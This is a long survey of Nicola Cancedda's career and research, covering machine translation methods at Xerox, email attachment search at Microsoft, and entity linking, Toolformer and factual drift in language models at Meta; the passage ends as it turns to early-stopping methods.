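# The career and research of Nicola Cancedda

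## Education, posts and present role

Nicola Cancedda researches machine learning and language at Meta in London, where he is a research scientist and manager in Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the company's long-term AI research organisation. He previously worked for Xerox in France and Microsoft in London. His first papers, in the 1990s, were about extracting facts from text and generating documents automatically. He spent most of his time at Xerox working on translation and comparing documents. Since 2024 he has written mainly about large language models, particularly what happens inside them when they refuse a request or make something up.

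Cancedda's career has followed a change in the field's methods. Around 2000, language software relied heavily on hand-written grammars or on statistics simple enough to inspect. The models he now studies acquire their abilities in training, and their makers cannot tell just by inspecting the finished system how it arrives at an answer.

In the middle of his career, Cancedda worked on statistical machine translation, in which programs learn from large collections of translated text. *SMART* (Cancedda, 2006), the outline of a European project he led, dates the approach to the late 1980s, when researchers began to estimate the parameters of a probabilistic model from human translations instead of writing rules. The early models matched single words across two languages. By 2006 the best systems matched short phrases, scored each possible translation on several weighted criteria and searched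 for the one with the highest total.

One of those criteria came from a language model, which predicts the next piece of text from what came before. In 2006 such models mostly worked by counting, for example, how often "tea" follows "a cup of" in a large body of English. They took in only the last few words, and Cancedda complained that the output was sometimes "grossly ungrammatical and hardly intelligible". Today's language models are neural networks that still learn by predicting the next piece of text, but they can take in many pages at once, and people use them to write, answer questions and reason.

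The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Between reading one token and predicting the next, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in layer after layer. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining this internal computation, while other methods use only the output text. In *Interpreting and Controlling Intermediate Representations in Large Language Models*, for a seminar in Cambridge, Cancedda (2024) explained the interest in this research by saying that language models had reshaped AI, "yet we do not really understand how they work".

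### Rome and the first papers

Meta's profile page, *Nicola Cancedda*, and his Cambridge biography both call him an alumnus of the University of Rome "La Sapienza", but neither gives a degree, subject or year. In 2009, MIT Press published a book he had co-edited. The publisher's notice to a linguists' mailing list (Scorziello, 2009, *20.327, Books*) also omits his education and gives only his employer and research group.

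The CSAuthors bibliography *Nicola Cancedda* lists at least 59 publications between 1995 and 2025. The first is Ciravegna and Cancedda (1995), *Integrating Shallow and Linguistic Techniques for Information Extraction from Text*, which tried to combine two kinds of text analysis. Statistical methods such as keyword counts were fast and easy to apply to new subjects, but imprecise. Full grammatical analysis was precise, but slow and prone to fail on unexpected input. Ciravegna and Cancedda's design used the fast methods to find the interesting passages and sent only those to the parser, the program that works out sentence structure. They had only preliminary results. A second paper, on generating hypertext automatically, followed in 1997.

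### Xerox Research Centre Europe

Xerox was the first of the three employers Meta names. Cancedda was there by April 2000, the date of *Experiments with Corpus-based LFG Specialization*, which gives his and his co-author Christer Samuelsson's address as Xerox Research Centre Europe in Meylan, next to Grenoble. LFG, or lexical-functional grammar, is a formalism for describing a language's syntax. Large LFG grammars allow many spurious readings of a sentence, which slow down parsing. Cancedda and Samuelsson used a collection of texts to prune an English and a French grammar. Parsing became up to six times faster, but the grammars lost about 13% of their coverage. In a second paper that year, *Corpus-Based Grammar Specialization*, they treated the pruning as an optimisation problem, with a single measure that combined coverage, ambiguity and grammar size.

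That was still work on handwritten rules. Over the next few years he moved to methods that learn from text, first kernels for comparing sequences of words and then, from 2005, statistical translation. By 2009 he was in Xerox's Cross-Language Technologies group and was one of the four editors of the MIT Press book *Learning machine translation*, with Cyril Goutte, Marc Dymetman and George Foster. The editors also wrote the opening chapter, a 37-page primer on statistical translation, and the table of contents lists Cancedda as its first author.

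He also coordinated SMART (Statistical Multilingual Analysis for Retrieval and Translation) from October 2006 to September 2009. According to the University of Southampton's *Statistical Multi-Lingual Analysis for Retrieval and Translation (SMART)*, the European Commission funded it as a three-year research project. The partners came from universities in Britain, Finland and Italy, research institutes in Slovenia and Canada, and two smaller companies, Amebis and Celer Soluciones. The budget was €3.5 million, of which the EU paid €2.3 million. In his slides for the project's final review in Luxembourg, Cancedda (2009) quoted the original proposal's complaint that the field had "Much incremental research, little risky disruptive research". The partners had proposed to remedy this by bringing machine learning closer to translation.

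It is uncertain when he left Xerox. The news service ICT Results, in *The world* (2010), still introduced him as a Xerox researcher in June 2010. His translation papers continue until 2014. He wrote the last with Prashant Mathur and Sriram Venkatapathy, and Venkatapathy had also worked with him and Dymetman on a 2012 paper. These papers make it likely that he stayed until about 2014, but they don't prove it.

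Dymetman is by a clear margin his most frequent co-author in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers. The counts below come from the Anthology's *Nicola Cancedda* page.

| Co-author | Joint papers in the Anthology | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Dymetman | 11 | 2005–2012 |
| Éric Gaussier | 4 | 2001–2005 |
| Lucia Specia | 4 | 2009–2010 |
| Cyril Goutte | 3 | 2002–2005 |
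| Nora Kassner | 3 | 2022–2023 |
| Mikhail Plekhanov | 3 | 2022–2023 |

He worked with the first four during his Xerox years and with the last two at Meta. Gaussier and Goutte worked with him on the early statistical research. Specia joined him later, when the group was trying to estimate how good a given machine translation was, and Dymetman worked with him in both phases. The Anthology counts the French and English versions of one 2005 paper separately, which adds one to the totals for Dymetman, Gaussier and Goutte. It also leaves out most machine learning conferences, where much of his recent work has appeared.

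### Microsoft and "Reply With"

By August 2017 Cancedda was at Microsoft in London. On 8 August the company applied for a patent, *Intelligent query system for attachments*, with him among the 15 inventors. In November he spoke at an event run by BCS, the British professional body for computing, and BCS's programme, *Search Solutions 2017* (2017), lists him under "Bing/Microsoft". So he changed employers between June 2010 and August 2017, probably in the second half of that period.

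The patent, the talk and his one research paper from these years all concern the same product idea, which is to help people find files that others request by email. In *Reply With*, Van Gysel, Mitra and colleagues (2017) found that 14% of the replies in a public collection of company email contained a file or link, and that in 35% of those cases the item was already in the replier's mailbox. They built a system to suggest such items. A neural network selects words from the incoming message that would make a good search query. If a colleague asks for the transition document from a firm called Initech, the query might be "Initech transition". The mail program's ordinary search engine then runs the query on the recipient's mailbox, and the system ranks the attachments found.

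Training the network was difficult because people cannot tell by looking whether a query will work. Cancedda (2017) wrote in *Reply With*, his slides for the BCS talk, "There is no such thing as a good query in absolute"; it depends on the search engine. The team therefore used old emails, which show which file the person eventually sent. For each past request, they generated many candidate queries, ran them all, and kept those that ranked the right file near the top of the results. They called these "silver" queries, good enough to learn from but perhaps not the best possible. Ideally the network would have tried its own queries on the search engine throughout training, but that took far too many searches, while running the candidates once in advance was computationally heavy but feasible.

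The team used the public collection, which came from 279 people at a defunct technology company, and internal email volunteered by Microsoft employees, training on one and testing on the other. The method to beat turned out to be a crude search for the message's whole subject line. Cancedda reported on a slide that the network beat that baseline "significantly… but not by much".

Christophe Van Gysel, the paper's first author, came from the University of Amsterdam and did the work as an intern. Bhaskar Mitra, Matteo Venanzi, Roy Rosemarin and Grzegorz Kukla of Microsoft appear with Cancedda on both the paper and the patent.

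The CSAuthors bibliography lists only two publications by Cancedda between 2014 and 2022, "Reply With" and an encyclopedia entry on cross-lingual text mining with the same title as one he published in 2010. Product work may explain why he published so little. In both of his recent biographies, he says he led the transfer of research results into large-scale production, although he does not link this work to a particular employer.

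### Meta

Meta gives no start date for Cancedda, but he must have joined between November 2017 and 25 May 2022, the date of the oldest paper on Meta's list of his publications. Fortune (2025) recounts that by 2022 Meta had folded FAIR into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and that many FAIR researchers left as a result. A year later FAIR was back in favour for its part in Meta's recovery in generative AI. In April 2025 Fortune, citing the *Financial Times*, put FAIR's staff at around 1,000. London was one of FAIR's first three sites.

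Cancedda first worked there on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right person, place or thing in a database. His main collaborators on this were Kassner and Plekhanov, and Louis Martin, Fabio Petroni and Sebastian Riedel also co-wrote more than one of the papers. In 2023 he co-wrote the Toolformer paper, which describes a language model that learns to use outside tools such as a calculator.

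The titles of his papers from 2024 reflect his turn towards studying the inside of the models. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, published in August 2024, is one of the few research papers he has written alone. In his Cambridge talk that November, he also presented joint work on making models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. CSAuthors has 4 entries for him in 2024 and 11 in 2025, the most for any year of his career, though several of the 2025 entries are preprints.

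Cancedda's co-authors have changed along with his research subject. He wrote *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) with Zheng Zhao, an intern from the University of Edinburgh, and with Yeskendir Koishekenov, Xianjun Yang and Naila Murray, all of Meta. None of these four appears among his co-authors in the Anthology.

In June 2026, Meta's page on him still described Cancedda as a research scientist and manager with FAIR in London, working on how large language models "realize complex behaviors to make them safer and more efficient". The newest paper on that page dates from August 2024, so Meta may not have revised the text for some time. Zhao and colleagues also place him at FAIR in a version of their paper dated 24 February 2026. But the paper first came out in October 2025, and authors often keep the affiliation under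 which they did the work, so it may not reflect his position at that date.

In the same version, his contact address is from the ACM, the international computing society, rather than Meta. Researchers commonly use such addresses because they can keep them when they change jobs, so this is not evidence that he has left Meta.

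## Comparing and translating texts at Xerox

### Word-sequence kernels

Around 2000, most programs for sorting documents by topic compared how often each word occurred and ignored word order. In *Text Classification using String Kernels*, Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues (2002) instead compared texts by the sequences of characters they shared, even when other characters came in between. In *Word-Sequence Kernels*, Cancedda, Gaussier and colleagues (2003) did the same with sequences of whole words.

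A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are, so that a learning algorithm can compare them without listing all their features. Here the features would be all possible sequences of, say, two words. The collection that Cancedda and colleagues used for their tests had about 53,000 distinct words, which makes nearly three billion such pairs. Their kernel gets the same result from the two texts alone:

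Kₙ(s, t) = Σ λ^(l(i) + l(j))

The sum runs over every pair of places, i in text s and j in text t, where the same n words occur in the same order. The lengths l(i) and l(j) are the numbers of words from the first match to the last, including any unmatched words in between. The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra word in a gap lowers the score.

With n = 2, the texts "machine translation research" and "machine learning translation" share only one two-word sequence, "machine translation". It spans two words in the first text and three in the second, so with λ = 0.5 the score is 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Long texts would score highly just for being long, so the method divides the result by √(K(s, s) × K(t, t)), which gives identical texts a score of 1. Each of these phrases contains two pairs of adjacent words and one pair with a gap, so it scores 2 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁶ = 0.141 against itself.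 The normalised similarity is 0.031 / 0.141, or 0.22.

Adding up the matches one by one soon becomes impractical, so Cancedda's group, like Lodhi and colleagues, went through the texts step by step, keeping a running total of partial matches and multiplying it by λ to shrink it with each further word. The computing time depends on the length of the texts, not the size of the vocabulary. Comparing words is therefore faster than comparing characters, since a document contains about a tenth as many words as characters.

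The group also had a reason to expect words to work better than character sequences. Sorting documents by character sequences had worked about as well as sorting them by word counts, even though the sequences mean nothing by themselves. Cancedda and colleagues suspected that the useful sequences were rough versions of word stems. They trained a classifier on character sequences and looked at which ones influenced its decisions. Of the five-character sequences with a strong influence, 90% closely resembled a stem or two neighbouring stems, compared with 46% of the rest.

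They then refined the formula. In one version, each word has two decay factors, one for when it matches and one for when it falls in a gap. "Gas only injection" is still about injecting gas, but "gas assist plastic injection" is mainly about injecting plastic, so skipping a noun should lower the score more than skipping an adverb. Matches on rare words can also count for more than matches on common ones. Another version gives partial credit for words with related meanings, even in different languages, so a bilingual dictionary would be enough to compare an English text with a French one. The group worked out the mathematics of this version but did not test it.

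They tested on the ten most common topics in Reuters-21578, a standard collection of news stories, using 9,603 stories for training and 3,299 for testing. The percentages here are break-even points, where precision (the share of selected stories that belong to a topic) equals recall (the share of the topic's stories that the classifier finds).

Word order made almost no difference. A kernel that matched word pairs in any order scored 91.5%, and one that required the same order scored 91.3%. Gaps between words also had little effect, with a score of 91.6% whether they were forbidden or ignored. Longer sequences raised precision but reduced recall by more. The best version of the new kernel, which penalised gaps more when they skipped rare words, reached 91.75%. A standard kernel on weighted word counts reached 91.74% with less computation.

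The method equalled the state of the art but did not improve on it. It was more useful for analysis, because changing one setting at a time let the group test separately whether order, distance and length matter. The results hold for sorting news by topic, where a story about wheat uses much the same words in any order. *Factored sequence kernels* (Mahé and Cancedda, 2008) later extended the approach to words that carry several linguistic descriptions at once.

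### Phrases with gaps

Word order and the distance between words matter far more in translation. The phrase-based systems of the early 2000s stored pairs of phrases, one in each language, but each phrase had to be made of adjacent words. Simard, Cancedda and colleagues (2005), in *Translating with non-contiguous phrases*, gave the example "Mary switches her table lamp off". French has different verbs for switching on (*allumer*) and off (*éteindre*), and a system that translates "switches" separately from "off" has no basis for choosing between them. French negation causes a similar problem because "ne" and "pas" stand on either side of the verb.

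Their phrases could therefore contain gaps, each standing for exactly one word. To translate "Je ne veux plus danser le tango", the program first writes "I" for "je". It then translates "veux" as "do … want", which has one gap. It translates "ne … plus" as "not … anymore", which has three gaps, and puts "not" in the first free position, just after "do". "Want" already fills the first of these gaps and "to tango" fills the other two, giving "I do not want to tango anymore".

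The program scored each candidate translation on seven weighted criteria. One was the number of gaps, which let the group adjust how much the program relied on phrases with gaps. The group chose the weights that gave the best result on NIST, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A small change in the weights can move a different translation to the top, which makes the NIST score jump. The group smoothed out these jumps by averaging over many candidate translations of each sentence, which let them use standard optimisation methods.

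They tested the system on French-to-English translation of Canadian parliamentary debates, collecting phrases from 931,000 sentences and testing on 500. The phrases came from word alignments, which are records of which words correspond in a sentence and its translation. They compared a standard alignment method with one developed at Xerox, which links groups of words whether or not the words are adjacent. The table also gives BLEU, another measure of overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

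| Source of phrases | Gaps allowed per phrase | Phrase pairs | NIST | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment, up to two groups combined | none | 642,000 | 6.77 | 0.336 |
| Standard alignment, up to two groups combined | up to 3 | 4.1 million | 6.71 | 0.328 |
| Xerox alignment, single groups | none | 193,000 | 6.79 | 0.337 |
| Xerox alignment, single groups | up to 3 | 218,000 | 6.95 | 0.352 |
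| Xerox alignment, up to two groups combined | none | 499,000 | 6.73 | 0.339 |
| Xerox alignment, up to two groups combined | up to 3 | 3.3 million | 6.97 | 0.355 |

An older word-based system scored 6.68 and 0.332. Gaps helped when the alignment had found them directly, but hurt slightly when the program made them by combining pieces of a standard alignment. The largest Xerox library did best, but one with a fifteenth as many phrases did nearly as well. Simard and colleagues concluded that the quality of the phrases mattered more than their number.

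The differences are small, and the test had only one human translation per sentence and no sentence of more than 30 words. The group believed the differences were real because they had seen them in other experiments too, but could not yet say which of the phrases with gaps helped. Xerox sought a patent on the method, *Machine translation using non-contiguous fragments of text*, with Cancedda, Cavestro and colleagues (2007) as the inventors.

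### Translation as a route

A program with a phrase library still has to choose phrases and order them, and the number of combinations is enormous. In his 2006 outline of the SMART project, Cancedda complained that all existing systems searched these combinations using rules of thumb, "with little or no performance guarantees".

The usual method, beam search, writes the translation from left to right, keeping only a limited number of promising beginnings. But those beginnings may cover different parts of the source sentence, so one that has translated the easy words looks better than one that has translated the hard ones. The program also cannot start with the clearest part of the sentence if that part belongs in the middle of the translation.

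In *Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation as a Traveling Salesman Problem*, Zaslavskiy, Dymetman and Cancedda (2009) recast the search for the best translation as one of the most studied problems in mathematics, in which a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. Kevin Knight had shown in 1999 that any travelling salesman problem can be rewritten as a translation problem, which proved that finding the best translation is at least as hard. Zaslavskiy and colleagues converted in the opposite direction so that translation could use solvers that others had spent decades improving.

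The group treated each source word as a country, and each phrase pair that could translate it as a city there. The tour must stop in every country exactly once. In the group's example, "cette traduction automatique est curieuse", the country "traduction" has one city for "translation" and another for "machine translation", which also has a city in the country "automatique". Once the tour enters "machine translation" in one country, it continues to the matching city in the other without penalty. The penalty for any other move combines the quality of the next phrase pair, the distance jumped in the French sentence and how well the new English words follow the last ones. One tour gives "this machine translation is strange", and another gives "this curious translation is automatic". The group used known conversions to turn this into the ordinary travelling salesman problem, then ran an existing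 solver called Concorde on it.

The method is limited because the length of a journey may depend only on the two cities it connects. This suits a language model that uses only the previous word, but good systems of the time used two or more. Merging short phrases into longer ones supplies the missing context but makes the map much larger. The map became unmanageable for real translation, so the group tested only the one-word version on that task.

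They began with an artificial task, putting 170 scrambled English sentences back in order. The Concorde solver found the provably best-scoring order, which beam search almost never found, even with several orders of magnitude more time. Concorde's sentences were also closer to the originals. However, the best-scoring order often scored higher than the original sentence. Better search could not have corrected these errors, because they came from the language model's scoring.

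Real translation produced maps of about 400 cities on average, and sometimes 2,000, too many for an exact solution, so the group used an approximate solver, starting from a rough beam-search translation. From English to French, this beat further beam search on both the system's own score and BLEU. From German to Spanish, it again scored higher on the system's own measure, but BLEU stayed around 0.24 for both methods, with no clear trend as they ran longer. The comparison somewhat favoured beam search, since the group had tuned the weights for it. Still, the German results, like the scrambled sentences, suggest that a better search only helps as far as the score it maximises reflects good translation. Xerox received a US patent for the method in 2013, *Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation as a Generalized Traveling Salesman Problem*, which names Zaslavskiy, Dymetman and Cancedda as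 inventors.

### Judging a translation without a reference

BLEU and NIST require a human translation for comparison, which a translator at work doesn't have. Cancedda told *The world* that "software providing inaccurate translations is worse than no translation", because correcting bad suggestions takes longer than working alone with a dictionary. A program that could identify its bad translations could withhold them.

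In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) predicted a quality score for each translated sentence, whereas earlier researchers had mostly sorted translations into good and bad. They measured 84 features of each sentence and its translation. For 54 of these, they needed access to the translation system's internal data, such as how many options it had abandoned during its search. They calculated the other 30 from the texts alone, using features such as the lengths of the two sentences, mismatched numbers and punctuation, and how common their word sequences were.

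Many of these features overlap, which makes ordinary regression unreliable. The group used partial least squares, a method that first condenses related features into a smaller set of variables. They also used it to rank the features by importance, then added them one at a time until the predictions stopped improving. The shorter lists of features gave better and steadier predictions than the full list.

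The main test used 4,000 sentences, translated from English to Spanish by four systems. Professional translators scored each translation from 1 (translate again from scratch) to 4 (fit for use). The predictions were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 points. For one system, the group also compared the predictions with standard measures, all of which used a human translation as a reference. The predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the translators' scores, compared with 0.38 for Meteor, the best of the standard measures, and 0.34 for BLEU.

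That is an impressive result for a method that works without a reference translation, but the comparison somewhat favoured the estimator. It had been trained on translators' scores for the same system, languages and kind of text, while the standard measures had no such training. A correlation of 0.60 also leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in the scores unexplained. The most practical finding may be that information from inside the translation system improved the estimates only slightly. The typical error was 0.69 with that information and 0.71 without it, so the method could also work on commercial systems whose internal data is unavailable to outsiders.

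Predicting how long a translator would need to correct a sentence went less well. On English-to-Russian texts from the car industry, the typical error for the three systems ranged from about 2 to 4 seconds per source word. At 2 seconds per word, the error for a 20-word sentence is 40 seconds. Specia and colleagues acknowledged that the errors might seem very large and called for more research. A year later, *A Dataset for Assessing Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics* (Specia, Cancedda and Dymetman, 2010) described a collection of 16,000 translations scored by professionals, intended as a standard test for such methods.

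### SMART and the later translation papers

Quality estimation was also part of SMART, the EU project Cancedda coordinated. According to his *SMART Final Review Meeting* (2009), it replaced one of the planned user trials. In another trial, professional translators produced 5 to 40% more words per hour with SMART's suggestions, and the slowest translators gained the most. *Learning Machine Translation*, the book he co-edited in 2009, was also meant to bring machine learning into translation.

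Cancedda published two papers in 2012 on the data behind translation systems. One, with Prasanth Kolachina as first author, is about predicting learning curves, which show how translation quality improves as the training data grows. The other, which he wrote alone, is about private access to phrase tables, the stored lists of phrase pairs that a system uses to translate.

The ACL Anthology lists several more of his translation papers, including work with Sara Stymne on generating compound words in languages that join words together, such as German. In 2006 he had complained that systems kept repeating mistakes after translators corrected them, and that translated texts on specialised subjects were scarce. His last two translation papers address these problems. In 2013 he and Shachar Mirkin compared ways of updating a system quickly, and his 2014 paper is about adapting a system to a new subject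 without any translated texts on it.

### After neural translation

Neural networks displaced phrase-based systems in the following years. A neural translator is a single network that reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation token by token. It has no phrase library, so whether phrases may contain gaps no longer matters. Large language models then took over much of the work. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported on the yearly comparison at WMT, the field's main conference, in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Their subtitle declares that the age of these models has arrived but that translation remains unsolved.

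Programs still have to choose among possible translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several versions of each passage, refining as it went. Language models then compared the versions in pairs and voted for the best. In 2009, Specia and colleagues had similarly proposed using their quality features to re-rank a system's candidate translations.

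Re-ranking of this kind is now common enough to distort comparisons. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use a quality estimator to choose their output, and leaves the official ranking to human judges. Quality estimates can also guide training. One method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* trains a translation system on preferences from a quality estimator instead of from people, and human evaluators confirmed that the translations improved.

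Quality estimation has been a shared research task since at least WMT's *Shared Task* (2012), and it remains unsolved. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared methods with and without a human reference on 16 language pairs. Large language models were best at identifying which translation system was better overall. On individual passages, three fairly simple measures that use a reference did best, the reverse of the 2009 result. However, the newer test was much broader, with many languages and about 20 translation systems for each pair, while the 2009 estimator was tested on only one system and familiar material. Lavie and colleagues also found that current methods can overrate fluent text that has little to do with the source.

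Reference translations are meanwhile becoming scarcer. WMT (2026) planned to supply them for only some languages, using machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. Privacy is also a concern again, because the best estimators run on other companies' large models and users must send their texts to those companies. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, showed that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which users can run themselves, are highly competitive at ranking translation systems. The organisers of WMT's 2026 evaluation task reached a similar conclusion in their findings, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites under the title "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

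## Entity linking, tool use and factual errors at Meta

### Entity linking

At Meta, Cancedda first worked on entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a database called a knowledge base. For example, a program must decide whether "Paris" in a news report means the French capital, the town in Texas or a person. The usual method around 2020 turned the name and every entry into vectors (lists of numbers) and picked the closest entry, which required keeping millions of vectors in memory.

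In *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (2021), De Cao, Wu and colleagues had a language model write the entry's name instead, token by token. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To stop the model from making up names, the program stores all the valid ones in a tree that branches at each token, and the model may only choose tokens that continue a valid name. The tree holds 89 million names for 20 million entries in 2.2 gigabytes, about a tenth of the storage the best earlier multilingual system needed.

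The model learned from some 730 million Wikipedia links in 105 languages. On Mewsli-9, a test with 289,087 mentions from news articles in nine languages, it linked 90.6% correctly, compared with 89.0% for the earlier system. Three years later, *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) still listed it as the best system on that test. It identifies entries only by name, so it can confuse people who share one. In a Serbian article about Marko Stojanović, president of the World Mime Organisation, it linked his name to a lawyer called Marko Stojanović instead of the actor.

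A knowledge base also goes out of date. English Wikipedia was gaining more than 17,000 entries a month when Kassner, Petroni and colleagues (2022), in *EDIN*, studied entities that had no entry yet. They started from a vector-based linker whose knowledge ended in September 2019 and tested it on news up to March 2022. By then, Wikipedia had 700,000 new entries, including one for COVID-19.

Their program searches a sample of newer text for everything that looks like a mention and groups mentions with similar vectors. If a group has no close match in the knowledge base, the program treats it as a new entity. It joins the sentences that contain the mentions, computes one vector from them and adds that vector to the index. They then train the linker again.

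This let the old linker, which previously could not link any mention of a new entity, link 20.8% of them correctly. Of the links it made to new entities, 43.1% were correct. One difficulty was telling new entities from old ones in new contexts. "Vaccine" and "blood tests", for example, looked like new entities because they now appeared in stories about COVID. Many new entities also never occurred in the sample. The answers counted as correct came from a newer version of the group's linker, not from people, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for judging their accuracy.

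Meta lists two more entity-linking papers by Cancedda and others from 2023, *Multilingual End to End Entity Linking* and *Polar Ducks and Where to Find Them*. By then he had also worked on a more general way to connect language models to outside information.

### Toolformer

Language models in early 2023 could write fluent prose but often failed at arithmetic, got facts wrong and did not know the date. Earlier researchers had taught models to use existing programs that handled these tasks well, but relied on either large numbers of human-made examples or instructions written for a single task. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to use ordinary text to learn when a tool would help.

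Timo Schick and Jane Dwivedi-Yu wrote the paper with Cancedda, Roberto Dessì, Maria Lomeli, Roberta Raileanu, Thomas Scialom and Luke Zettlemoyer. They do not specify who did what. Meta's publication list also includes Eric Hambro as an author.

The model had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English and a question-answering system, itself a language model with access to documents. It called a tool by writing the tool's name and an input, such as `Calculator(400 / 1400)`. The model generated its own training examples in four steps.

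1. **Propose.** The model reads a few human-written examples of calls and then a passage from the web, such as "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." It suggests places where a call might help and what to ask. By default, the program considers up to five places, each with at least a 5% probability of a call, and up to five calls at each.
2. **Run.** The program carries out every proposed call and records the result, here 0.29.
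3. **Filter.** The program keeps a call only if its result makes the next words of the passage easier to predict.
4. **Train.** It inserts the remaining calls and results into the original passages, and the model trains on them.

Ease of prediction is measurable because a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a good prediction has a low loss. Schick and colleagues took a weighted average over the next five tokens, with weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so that calls would end up close to where they were useful. The program keeps a call if

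L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the loss when the model's input includes the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but not its result. The margin τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which yielded few examples.

As an example with invented losses, suppose the loss on the words after "400 (or" is 2.0 with no call, 1.8 when the model is given `Calculator(400 / 1400)` without an answer, and 0.9 when it is also given the answer, 0.29. Then L⁻ is 1.8 and L⁺ is 0.9. The difference of 0.9 is above 0.5, so the program keeps the call. A pointless call, `Calculator(400 + 1400)`, might lower the loss only from 1.8 to 1.7, and the program would discard it. L⁻ is the lower of the two losses without the answer because the wording of a call can give away part of the answer, and the result has to add something beyond that.

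The filter is a good but imperfect guide to usefulness. A calendar call just before "March 10" lowered the loss by 2.11. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" found a pop song unrelated to the passage, yet still lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of the filter's margin.

Once trained, the model generates text as usual until it produces the symbol that marks the start of a tool's result. The program then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

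The group started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). They compared the trained version, Toolformer, with plain GPT-J, Toolformer with its tools switched off, and two much larger models without tools, OPT (66 billion parameters) and the original GPT-3 (175 billion). The group gave none of the models worked examples of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests.

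| Test | Main tool | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a fact (T-REx) | Question answering | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | Calculator | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Wikipedia search | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Working out dates (Dateset) | Calendar | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| German questions about English texts (MLQA) | Translator | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

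OPT scored below Toolformer on all five. A copy of GPT-J trained on the same web text without tool calls scored within about two points of the original, so the gains did not come from training on more text. The extra training lowered scores in some languages, including German, and the translation tool only partly made up for it. With its tools turned off, Toolformer predicted ordinary text as well as the copy trained without calls, so learning to make calls had not damaged its general ability.

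The training was better at teaching the model how to use tools than when to use them, so the large gains on facts and arithmetic depended partly on how the group ran the tests. They made the model start a call whenever a call was among its ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. Without this rule, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, another test, and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it scored with no tools. With the rule, it called a tool on every question and scored 26.3%. On T-REx it did well even without the rule, scoring 47.8%, and tended to call tools on questions where it would otherwise have done badly.

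Schick and colleagues listed other limits. Toolformer could not feed one tool's output into another, because the program had generated the calls for each tool separately. It also could not refine a search or look through several results. Small changes in wording could affect whether it made a call, and it did not account for the computation a call required. The method also needed a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

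Tool use has since become routine for language models. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Toolformer's five tools could only look things up or compute, but many newer ones can take actions, such as editing files or sending emails. The share of these action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% over the period, though Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool-using agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

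Training methods have also multiplied. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides them into prompting, supervised training and training by reward. But when to call a tool is still an open question. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), current agents call tools indiscriminately, even when the model could answer directly.

### Drifting into error

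A model without tools can only rely on what it learned in training, and the longer it writes, the more likely it is to run out of correct things to say. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro, Voita and Cancedda (2024) measured this by having Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies of 500 people. They used an automatic checker to split each biography into single facts and compare them with Wikipedia.

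Their semantic drift score measures how clearly a text separates its correct facts from the wrong ones that follow. For each possible dividing point in the text, they average the share of facts before it that are right and the share after it that are wrong. The score is the highest of these averages. If 88% of the facts before the best dividing point are right and 78% of those after it are wrong, the score is 0.83. A text with all its correct facts before its wrong ones would score 1.

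The biographies had an average drift score of 0.78. Since the program always picks the best dividing point, facts in random order can also score above 0.5, so the group checked how often shuffling the facts would give as high a score. By this test, more than 40% of the texts drifted. Drift often began early, with the dividing point falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of the texts. GPT-4 got more facts right than Llama 2 but had the same average drift score.

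If the errors come late, stopping early should improve accuracy. Without early stopping, Llama 2 wrote about 44 facts per biography, and 45% of them were correct. Cutting each text at its dividing point raised accuracy to 82%, but finding that point requires knowing which facts are wrong. Spataru and colleagues therefore tried methods that a working system could use.

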